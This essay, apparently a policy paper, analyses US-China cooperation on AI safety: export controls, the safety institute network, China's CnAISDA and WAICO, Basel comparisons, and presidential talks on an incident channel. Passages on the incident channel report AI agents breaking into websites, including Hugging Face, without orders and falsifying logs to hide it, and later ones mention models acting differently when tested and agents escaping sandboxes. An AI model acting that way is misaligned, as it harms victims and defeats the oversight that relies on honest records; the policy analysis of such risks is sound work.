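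The opposing argument is that a government confident of its lead can negotiate with less risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies should secure an advantage in AI, partly by denying chips to their adversaries, and then offer to share AI's benefits with countries that cooperated. In Joseph Grieco's terms, a United States well ahead of China would have less reason to worry if China gained more from a shared safety method. It could also offer to relax some controls in return for concessions.

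This argument assumes that Washington would use its lead to make a deal. Many supporters of the controls want the lead for its own sake. The chairman of the House China committee welcomed the November rule, saying the best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Controls that are never negotiable give Beijing no reason to concede anything. And if Washington trades them away for other benefits, as it partly did with the H200, they do less to preserve the lead that was supposed to make it confident.

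Events in November 2026 count against the strongest version of the opponents' claim. On the day the rule took effect, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for more communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pushed the rule through, was also preparing AI talks with China. But the two governments might have agreed on more without the rule, and their planned system for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working that week. There is also little sign that the controls brought China to the talks, since Xi had his own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

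Export rules don't stop presidents and ministers from meeting, but engineers and testers need to know in advance what the rules allow them to tell each other. After the Huawei listing, the Commerce Department took thirteen months to give them an answer.

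## The AI safety institute network without China

The institute network has worked without China from the start. The US Commerce Department held the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China had no seat, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) from DigiChina, a research project at Stanford University.

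A year earlier, China had seemed likely to be part of the network. In November 2023 Britain invited it to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, despite fierce objections. China signed the summit's declaration, which promised support for "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". In May 2024 Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul, but China was not among the governments that agreed there to create the network.

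### What the members do together

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a publicly downloadable model from the American company Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results.

The number of attempts an institute allows can by itself greatly change the success rate it reports. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. An institute that allows one attempt per task will report about 30 per cent. One that allows ten and counts any success will report about 97 per cent, because the chance of failing all ten is 0.7 to the tenth power, or slightly under 3 per cent.

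In 2025 Singapore's institute led an exercise in which members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Members also tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. Such tests were so new that the members focused more on learning how to run them than on the models' scores.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain became its coordinator. The change reflected "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. American politics probably mattered too, since the Trump administration had removed the word from its own institute's name six months earlier.

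The members then began to write down what they agreed on. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised the results in February 2026 in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods so that others can repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. The American standards agency, NIST, also published the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States was still taking part.

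In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, which includes advice on getting the best performance out of a model. The network still had the same ten members, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute published an article on what testers should disclose. It recommended that testers be open about their methods but withhold test questions on biological and cyber weapons and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues saw much the same dangers in sharing tests between rivals, so allies also have reasons to withhold some information from one another.

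Chinese testers can read the network's published guidance, but they miss its joint exercises, in which teams can ask each other why their scores differed, and the chance to get to know their foreign colleagues.

### China's counterpart

China launched its own counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) brings together eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Chinese version of its name lists development before safety.

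Singer, Elmgren and Guest conducted dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) and concluded that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people.

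CnAISDA's status as an AI safety institute depends partly on whether such an institute must test models itself. Several of CnAISDA's members test models, both for content the government dislikes and for dangers that worry foreign institutes, such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Its loose structure should not disqualify CnAISDA, because Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

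CnAISDA's unclear official standing is a bigger problem. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the launch, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department gave it. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a 2026 commentary, that China still has no specialised central agency for AI safety like the American one. Several ministries and the internet regulator share the work.

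Unlike the officials on the Basel Committee, CnAISDA's professors cannot make commitments on behalf of any regulator at home. But the American centre cannot impose rules on companies either, so the network could hardly demand such authority only from China.

CnAISDA has become more active since 2025. In July 2026 it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on how to test frontier models and whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards. More than 70 people took part, including members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), an account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The account does not name any foreign institute as a participant. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award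 winner, told the meeting that trust required open methods and tests that others could repeat, nearly the same principles the network had agreed on five months earlier.

### Why China is absent

DigiChina's researchers found no clear account of why China was left out. Observers have offered several explanations, which do not exclude one another.

Security is the most obvious reason to exclude China from the network. American officials had said they were worried that China would misuse AI, and some testing methods could help a rival. But the network handles few of the most sensitive secrets. Companies give the American and British institutes access to unreleased models under separate agreements, and Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, advised against extending that access to the whole network. Protecting those secrets is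 therefore a poor reason to exclude China from the network's work on languages or statistical uncertainty.

China also had no clear counterpart to send in November 2024. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role, and CnAISDA appeared only three months later. However, France did not announce its institute until January 2025, and Australia announced one in November 2025, a year after it had helped to found the network. The founders evidently did not require the countries they wanted as members to have an institute already.

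That suggests a club of like-minded governments. Most of the founding members were American allies or close partners, and they had agreed to cooperate before the network existed. But India only partly fits this explanation. It announced its own institute in January 2025 and signed the American declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, yet AISI did not list it among the network's members in July 2026. The founders may simply have begun with governments they already worked with and been slow to admit others.

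China may also prefer to discuss AI at the United Nations, where developing countries have more votes and the United States cannot choose the members. CnAISDA's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reprint, calls for the UN to be the central platform for governing AI, but also for safety institutes to organise talks on common risks. DigiChina reports speculation that Chinese officials delayed announcing an institute because they feared the embarrassment of creating one and then not being invited.

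Most plausibly, a group of friendly governments formed the network quickly, before China had a body to represent it, and security concerns have since made it difficult to invite China. None of the evidence shows that China applied and the members refused.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025, after the San Francisco meeting, so the new organisation cannot explain China's absence there. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. No G7 or European Union country joined, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico,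 China's AI club* points out.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) emphasises that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter. But WAICO is independent of the UN system, so China can present it as supporting the UN while hosting WAICO's headquarters and holding the treaty documents.

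Its founding agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most of the practical plans concern development, such as sharing technology, coordinating national strategies and bringing AI into industry and medicine. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Little of this resembles the institute network's testing, so for now the two bodies serve mostly different purposes.

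WAICO has grown quickly. It had 38 founding members by November 2026, and China had been the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. That month China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports.

WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, showed why Washington would be reluctant. Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics, but they also condemned "unilateral coercive measures" and accused the United States and Israel of using AI in an attack that killed schoolchildren, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. The Basel Committee's members avoid such quarrels partly because they send bank supervisors, who discuss little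 except banks, whereas WAICO's members send diplomats, who can discuss almost anything connected with AI.

### Basel's years as a closed club

The Basel Committee was also a club of rich countries for a long time. It had only twelve member countries until 2001, and it did not invite China until March 2009, about 34 years after it was founded at the end of 1974. The institute network is only two years old, so its present membership is weak evidence of who will belong in 2040.

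China helped write some of the Committee's standards twelve years before it had a seat. Its central bank joined the Bank for International Settlements in 1996. A year later the Committee published its Core Principles, a set of general standards for supervising banks, which it had drafted with officials from several non-member countries, including China and Russia. The institute network could involve China in drafting a guide to testing in the same way.

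But the Committee lost little by leaving China out in its early years. Until the end of the 1970s, a single state bank did nearly all of China's ordinary banking, and a failure there would not have endangered a bank in New York. By contrast, China was already one of the two leading AI developers when the network first met. If the members wait as long as bank supervisors did to admit China, they will have no Chinese colleagues while people are learning how to control the technology.

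The banking supervisors also expanded their membership only after G20 leaders called for it, and the institute network has no comparable body above it that includes China.

### The case for and against admitting China

Adan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, set out the main considerations shortly before the San Francisco meeting. A dangerous model can harm people in any country, whoever built it. Many companies in the member countries also use Chinese models, which they can download free, so these countries would benefit if Chinese developers tested those models thoroughly. If China and the network developed separate methods, a company selling in both markets might need to test everything twice, and neither side could easily interpret the other's results.

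China also has testing tools to contribute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory built OpenCompass, a widely used system for testing models, and a set of test questions that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

The first argument against admitting China is that sensitive information could leak. An institute might not explain how it got the best performance out of a model if officials of a rival state were listening. In most member countries, developers let institutes test unreleased models voluntarily, and they could refuse if they feared that the results would reach Chinese competitors. The institutes would then know less about the most capable models.

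Two of CnAISDA's members would be especially awkward partners. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, which limits what American testers could share with it. The China Center for Information Industry Development, one of the ministry bodies, provides services to China's military industry.

Admitting China could also lead the United States to leave. The US government has told its own centre to look for hidden dangers in Chinese models, and many members of Congress would object to Chinese membership. American companies build most of the leading models, so the network would probably lose more if the United States left than it would gain if China joined.

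Adan and colleagues proposed tiered membership as a way round some of these problems:

| Tier | Who could join | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups and see all shared material |
| Associate | Countries with newer efforts, or ones that core members hesitate to work with | Join working groups and see some material, but not vote |
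| Observer | Other governments, universities, companies and international bodies | Advise on particular projects |

China could become an associate, or the network could admit particular Chinese institutions as observers and leave the government out. Britain gave China a status similar to an associate's at Bletchley Park, where it invited Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Adan and colleagues also suggested short projects as a trial. If a Chinese laboratory and a British institute worked badly together on one set of tests, the arrangement would end with the project.

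The tiers would protect secrets fairly well, but they could offend China. CnAISDA exists partly so that China can deal with foreign institutes as an equal, and the Basel Committee gave China full membership with two seats. Beijing might well refuse a permanent second-tier place when it leads an organisation of its own. Observer status for individual laboratories would be easier for both sides, because neither government would have to recognise the other's rank. Washington would also have less to object to, though the Entity List would still exclude some laboratories from some work.

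The network also had no formal procedure for choosing members when Adan and colleagues wrote, so somebody would first have to create the tiers. Even so, a complete ban on exchanging methods with China would now be stricter than American policy. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said the American and Chinese governments would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

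### Contact without membership

Scientists from both countries already work together on reports about AI. After the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and its dangers. For the first full edition, in January 2025, the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi served on the expert advisory panel and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua was a senior adviser. China supported the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States, which had supported the first, declined.

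The *Singapore Consensus* of May 2025 was less official. More than 100 researchers from eleven countries, including people from Tsinghua and the main American AI companies, agreed that research should prioritise better ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and stop systems after release. They thought even competitors could gain from sharing some of this research. Singapore is well placed to bring such people together because it belongs to the institute network and also works with Chinese laboratories. It has collaborated with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

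The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, whose 40 experts write an annual summary of the evidence but do not recommend policies. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and the United States each have two members, the most any country may have. American scientists therefore serve on the panel despite their government's vote, much as Chinese experts attended meetings of the AI safety institute network although China had not joined it.

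These reports can help officials in Washington and Beijing start from the same facts, which is roughly what Peter Haas expected experts to do for their governments. They are easy to agree on because nobody has to reveal a secret or change a law. A panel that concludes that agents sometimes disobey instructions still cannot find out whether a particular company's new model does.

### Similar rules, adopted separately

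The two countries can also end up with similar rules without negotiating. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies promised to decide in advance which risks would make them take extra precautions. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed at first, and two more joined later. But a Chinese industry alliance wrote its own commitments, and 17 companies signed them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues think ideas that spread this way, because they suit each country's interests, may last longer than formal international agreements.

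GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, finds similarities in official rules as well. Chinese standards and a draft American law both single out models that took about 10²⁶ calculations to train. At realistic speeds, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a month to do that many. Officials in both countries also want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents quickly, and a New York law requires them to do so within about 72 hours.

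These similarities are weaker than they look. The American threshold is in a draft, and government testing of models before release is voluntary for companies under the June 2026 executive order. California and New York require incident reporting, but Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically does. The Chinese example of testing before release is a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which cannot bind other developers.

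A common threshold can also miss some of the most capable models. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly 3 per cent of the threshold, yet V3 was among the best models of its time. If engineers in one country find more efficient methods first, the threshold will cover fewer of that country's dangerous models.

A country may also copy a rule without enforcing it, as China did for years after it wrote the Basel minimum into law in 1995. China's banks later met the minimum before any foreign team had reviewed the country's capital rules, so China or the United States might enforce a copied AI rule strictly for its own reasons. The other country would have trouble finding out whether the rule was being enforced, because neither the institute network nor WAICO sends anyone to check.

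## AI talks led by presidents and ministers

Chinese and American AI testers share no institution, so official contact between the two countries on AI has gone through presidents, ministers and their staffs. This is the opposite of technocratic insulation, because political leaders themselves decide whether to meet, choose the subjects and announce the results.

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans came mainly from the White House and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The two governments issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry.

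The two governments held no second round while Biden was president. But when he and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Camp and Bachman (2025) call this the most significant advance in the talks and describe the overall results as modest.

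The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could still let AI watch for incoming missiles. If the system wrongly reported an attack, a president would still make the decision, but on false information and perhaps within minutes. The commitment also required little change from the United States, which had already published a similar policy in 2022. Neither country can check whether the other keeps the commitment. Even so, it seems to be the only specific limit on the use of AI that both governments have put in writing.

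### Beijing and Washington

The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start a new round on AI safety. Former American officials supported the talks partly because the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

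On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent focused on creating a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents.

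Xi visited Washington later that week. The presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House listed the results in a *Fact Sheet* (2026) late that night, and China published its own account the next day.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly the same. Both governments promised a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". Since both called it the "next" exchange, they probably counted the New York talks as an earlier one.

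The Americans called the channel the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese called it the AI Dialogue. The White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the new term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This disagreement is a reason for caution about any promise that only one government has described, though it need not stop officials from running the channel.

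It was also unclear how much Trump wanted from the dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, he wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, by contrast, said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been the closest the official talks had come to the work of an AI safety institute. But this was a hope for the meeting, and Bessent's reported remarks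 afterwards were on other subjects.

Presidents Xi and Trump met on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. According to the Chinese account, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet released its account when Bloomberg wrote *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

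Trump went further, telling Fox News that both leaders wanted AI regulations for safety and would work on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails", also without defining them.

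A minimum is useful only if someone can tell whether a country has met it. A foreign reviewer can check a country's rules against the Basel minimum for bank capital, but a minimum guardrail for AI could mean anything from a duty to test every large model for help with biological weapons to a promise to answer the phone when the other government calls. Trump had also told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. He may see a deal between two presidents differently, but he seems unlikely to accept much more than a few simple rules.

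The promise on military AI is even less certain. Bessent said on television on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but VOA reports that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's own descriptions of the commitment also differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. Suppose a general orders an attack by 100 drones that choose their own targets. This would break the first version, because no person chose the targets, but not the second, because a person started the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's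 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the armed forces need clear rules on which decisions humans must make. Without such rules, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations and approve each attack only as a formality.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. KJZZ, AsiaOne and The Straits Times reported what the presidents discussed at the summit but mentioned no session of AI officials or experts. The two governments may have counted the summit as that round.

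| Subject | In writing | Reported by one side | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, 2024 | Nothing further | Each country applies it alone, without checks |
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent expected an exchange on testing models | Leaders and trade negotiators have discussed AI; a separate November session is unconfirmed |
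| Incident channel | Both governments, September 2026 | Bessent called it a direct channel for serious incidents | Not yet working when the presidents met in Shenzhen |
| Joint guardrails | No details | Trump announced them | Nothing known |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Nothing | Bessent described it | No known procedure |

### A finance ministry in charge

The American side in Geneva consisted mostly of diplomats and national security officials. In 2026 the Treasury took the lead, which had some advantages. Bessent and He already met regularly about trade, so the two governments could discuss AI without creating a new body. Bessent also had direct access to Trump. The Treasury represents the United States on the Financial Stability Board, so some of its staff have worked with Chinese officials on dangers that spread across borders.

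Because the same American and Chinese negotiators handle AI and tariffs, either government can easily use one to bargain over the other. If China restricted exports of rare earths again, Washington could cancel the next AI meeting to show its anger and lose little by doing so. Bank supervisors in Basel don't negotiate tariffs, which helps keep their work out of such disputes.

Bessent is also directly involved in the contest with China. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for the United States in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). His department helped write the November chip rule. When the Treasury punished a Chinese bank in 2012, the Federal Reserve was working with China on capital rules. In AI, one minister is responsible for both the pressure and the talks. Chinese negotiators can be sure that he speaks for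 the people imposing the controls, but they may suspect that he wants information about AI accidents in order to find weaknesses in Chinese models.

The Treasury doesn't test AI models either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, and it belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. KJZZ reports that Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent was more hawkish. Bessent later played down their differences. Any exchange on testing would need the two departments to work together. The military commitment would also need the Pentagon, whose officers would have to turn Bessent's televised remarks into orders.

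### What a working channel needs

The most urgent use of an incident channel would be to prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government health data portal, without anyone ordering them to. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

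The governments would first have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in the same article whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The experts VOA interviewed gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent getting into computers in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach the two leaders quickly.

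The threshold determines how often the channel is used. Suppose Chinese and American agents enter each other's networks 300 times in a year, and three of these intrusions cause serious damage. Triolo's trigger would produce 300 notices and Chan's only three. Handling 300 would give officials plenty of practice, but they would also disclose a lot about their companies and might miss a serious warning. With so few notices under Chan's trigger, staff might face a crisis without ever having used the channel.

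A government also has to learn of a serious AI incident before it can warn another government. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report such incidents. China already has some rules of this kind, but no US federal law specifically requires these reports.

Even an honest company may need time to realise what its AI agents have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company did not work out that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its August 2026 technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing would have had a week to decide for itself who was to blame. During that week the American government could only have said that it knew of no attack, as it would also have said if it had ordered one.

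A government would need to offer evidence to be believed, such as records of the agent's instructions and actions. Only technicians could judge whether those records were genuine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their work by falsifying logs, as VOA notes, so even honest officials could have passed on false evidence. Triolo expects that each country would need technical staff dedicated to the channel, perhaps in its existing AI safety institutions. The American centre has suitable people, but China would have to choose among several bodies. A channel created by presidents would therefore still depend on specialists who could talk to each other without waiting for instructions.

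Those specialists would also need rules about secrets. To show that an intrusion was accidental, an American official might have to explain which flaw the agent had used, and a Chinese official could pass this on to people who attack American networks. The governments could agree to report an unrepaired flaw only after a set time, or to describe an agent's purpose but not its methods, though either precaution would make the explanation somewhat harder to believe.

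Chan has suggested starting with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Officials would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and work out more detailed duties later. This would let the staff on both sides get to know each other, but it would not help much in a first serious crisis, when the useful facts would probably be secret.

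### Unofficial contact between experts

Unofficial meetings have been going on for much longer than official ones. Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security. Diplomats call such meetings Track II because the participants do not represent their governments. Many of them, however, once worked for their governments or still advise them.

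In a collection of essays, members of the group discussed misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposed common safety guidelines, sharing information about people who try to misuse models, and emergency channels. He argued that common guidelines would prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal uses whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. Common bank capital rules exist for a very similar reason.

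Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese members, broadly agreed with Chan but wanted small, separate steps, such as both countries adopting similar safeguards to stop AI from helping with chemical and biological weapons, without signing a joint agreement. He also insisted that safety measures should not hold back development or widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings was more doubtful, because computers and biological laboratories are much harder to inspect than nuclear sites. He thought such measures would succeed only if the major powers stopped using advanced technology against each other.

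The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together more computer scientists than foreign policy experts. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, or carry out serious cyber attacks on its own. These red lines are more specific than anything the two presidents have put in writing about AI outside nuclear weapons, but the scientists had no power to impose them.

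Unofficial experts can work out the details of an idea before governments are ready for it. The two governments have since agreed in principle to an emergency channel like the one Chan proposed, but hotlines are an old idea, so his group may not have persuaded them. Unofficial experts also cannot replace officials. Chan said in October 2026 that the official dialogue mattered because it gave Chinese participants a "green light from the top", according to China Daily. Camp and Bachman recommended adding more scientists and technical experts to the unofficial meetings, which seems sensible now that the governments need people who understand incident records and model tests.

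### Speed against durability

Leaders can act faster than technical committees when they want to. Four months after agreeing to talk, Trump and Xi had a planned incident channel. They could also discuss military AI, which no AI safety institute has the authority to negotiate. But announcing an arrangement takes much less work than making it function, and the channel was still not working eight weeks after the Washington summit.

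Arrangements that depend on leaders can also end when those leaders leave office. The Geneva talks did not continue after Trump replaced Biden. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times, but Trump had only about two years left in office.

Military contacts are a useful comparison because they have a regular schedule. American and Chinese naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, overlapping with the day the two presidents met. They reviewed how both sides had applied their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and agreed on topics for 2027, according to the Chinese state media report *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026). Officers from both countries had also met in Washington earlier that month to discuss crisis communication.

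The naval meetings began under a 1998 agreement and have outlasted several presidents, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A regular schedule makes contact easier to resume, but it does not guarantee contact during a crisis.

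Few of the experts who discussed the AI talks expect much more than this. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations allow. In his view, China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he thought a dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic, according to China Daily.

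Supporters mostly defend the talks as a start. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at the same event as Lewis, wanted experts to discuss how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build computing environments that agents cannot escape. Neither subject would need a binding promise from either government. Sheehan also hoped that the November meeting would turn the talks into a structured, continuing dialogue. That would do the most to make the talks last, because officials with a fixed next meeting do not need their presidents to revive the subject each time.

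As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month. Washington had cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit largely as a backdrop for their meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. Their most pressing business was a tariff truce that would expire on 10 January. If they failed to extend it, Bessent and He would have to decide whether to keep discussing AI anyway. Their governments had set no date in the September texts for any exchange after November.
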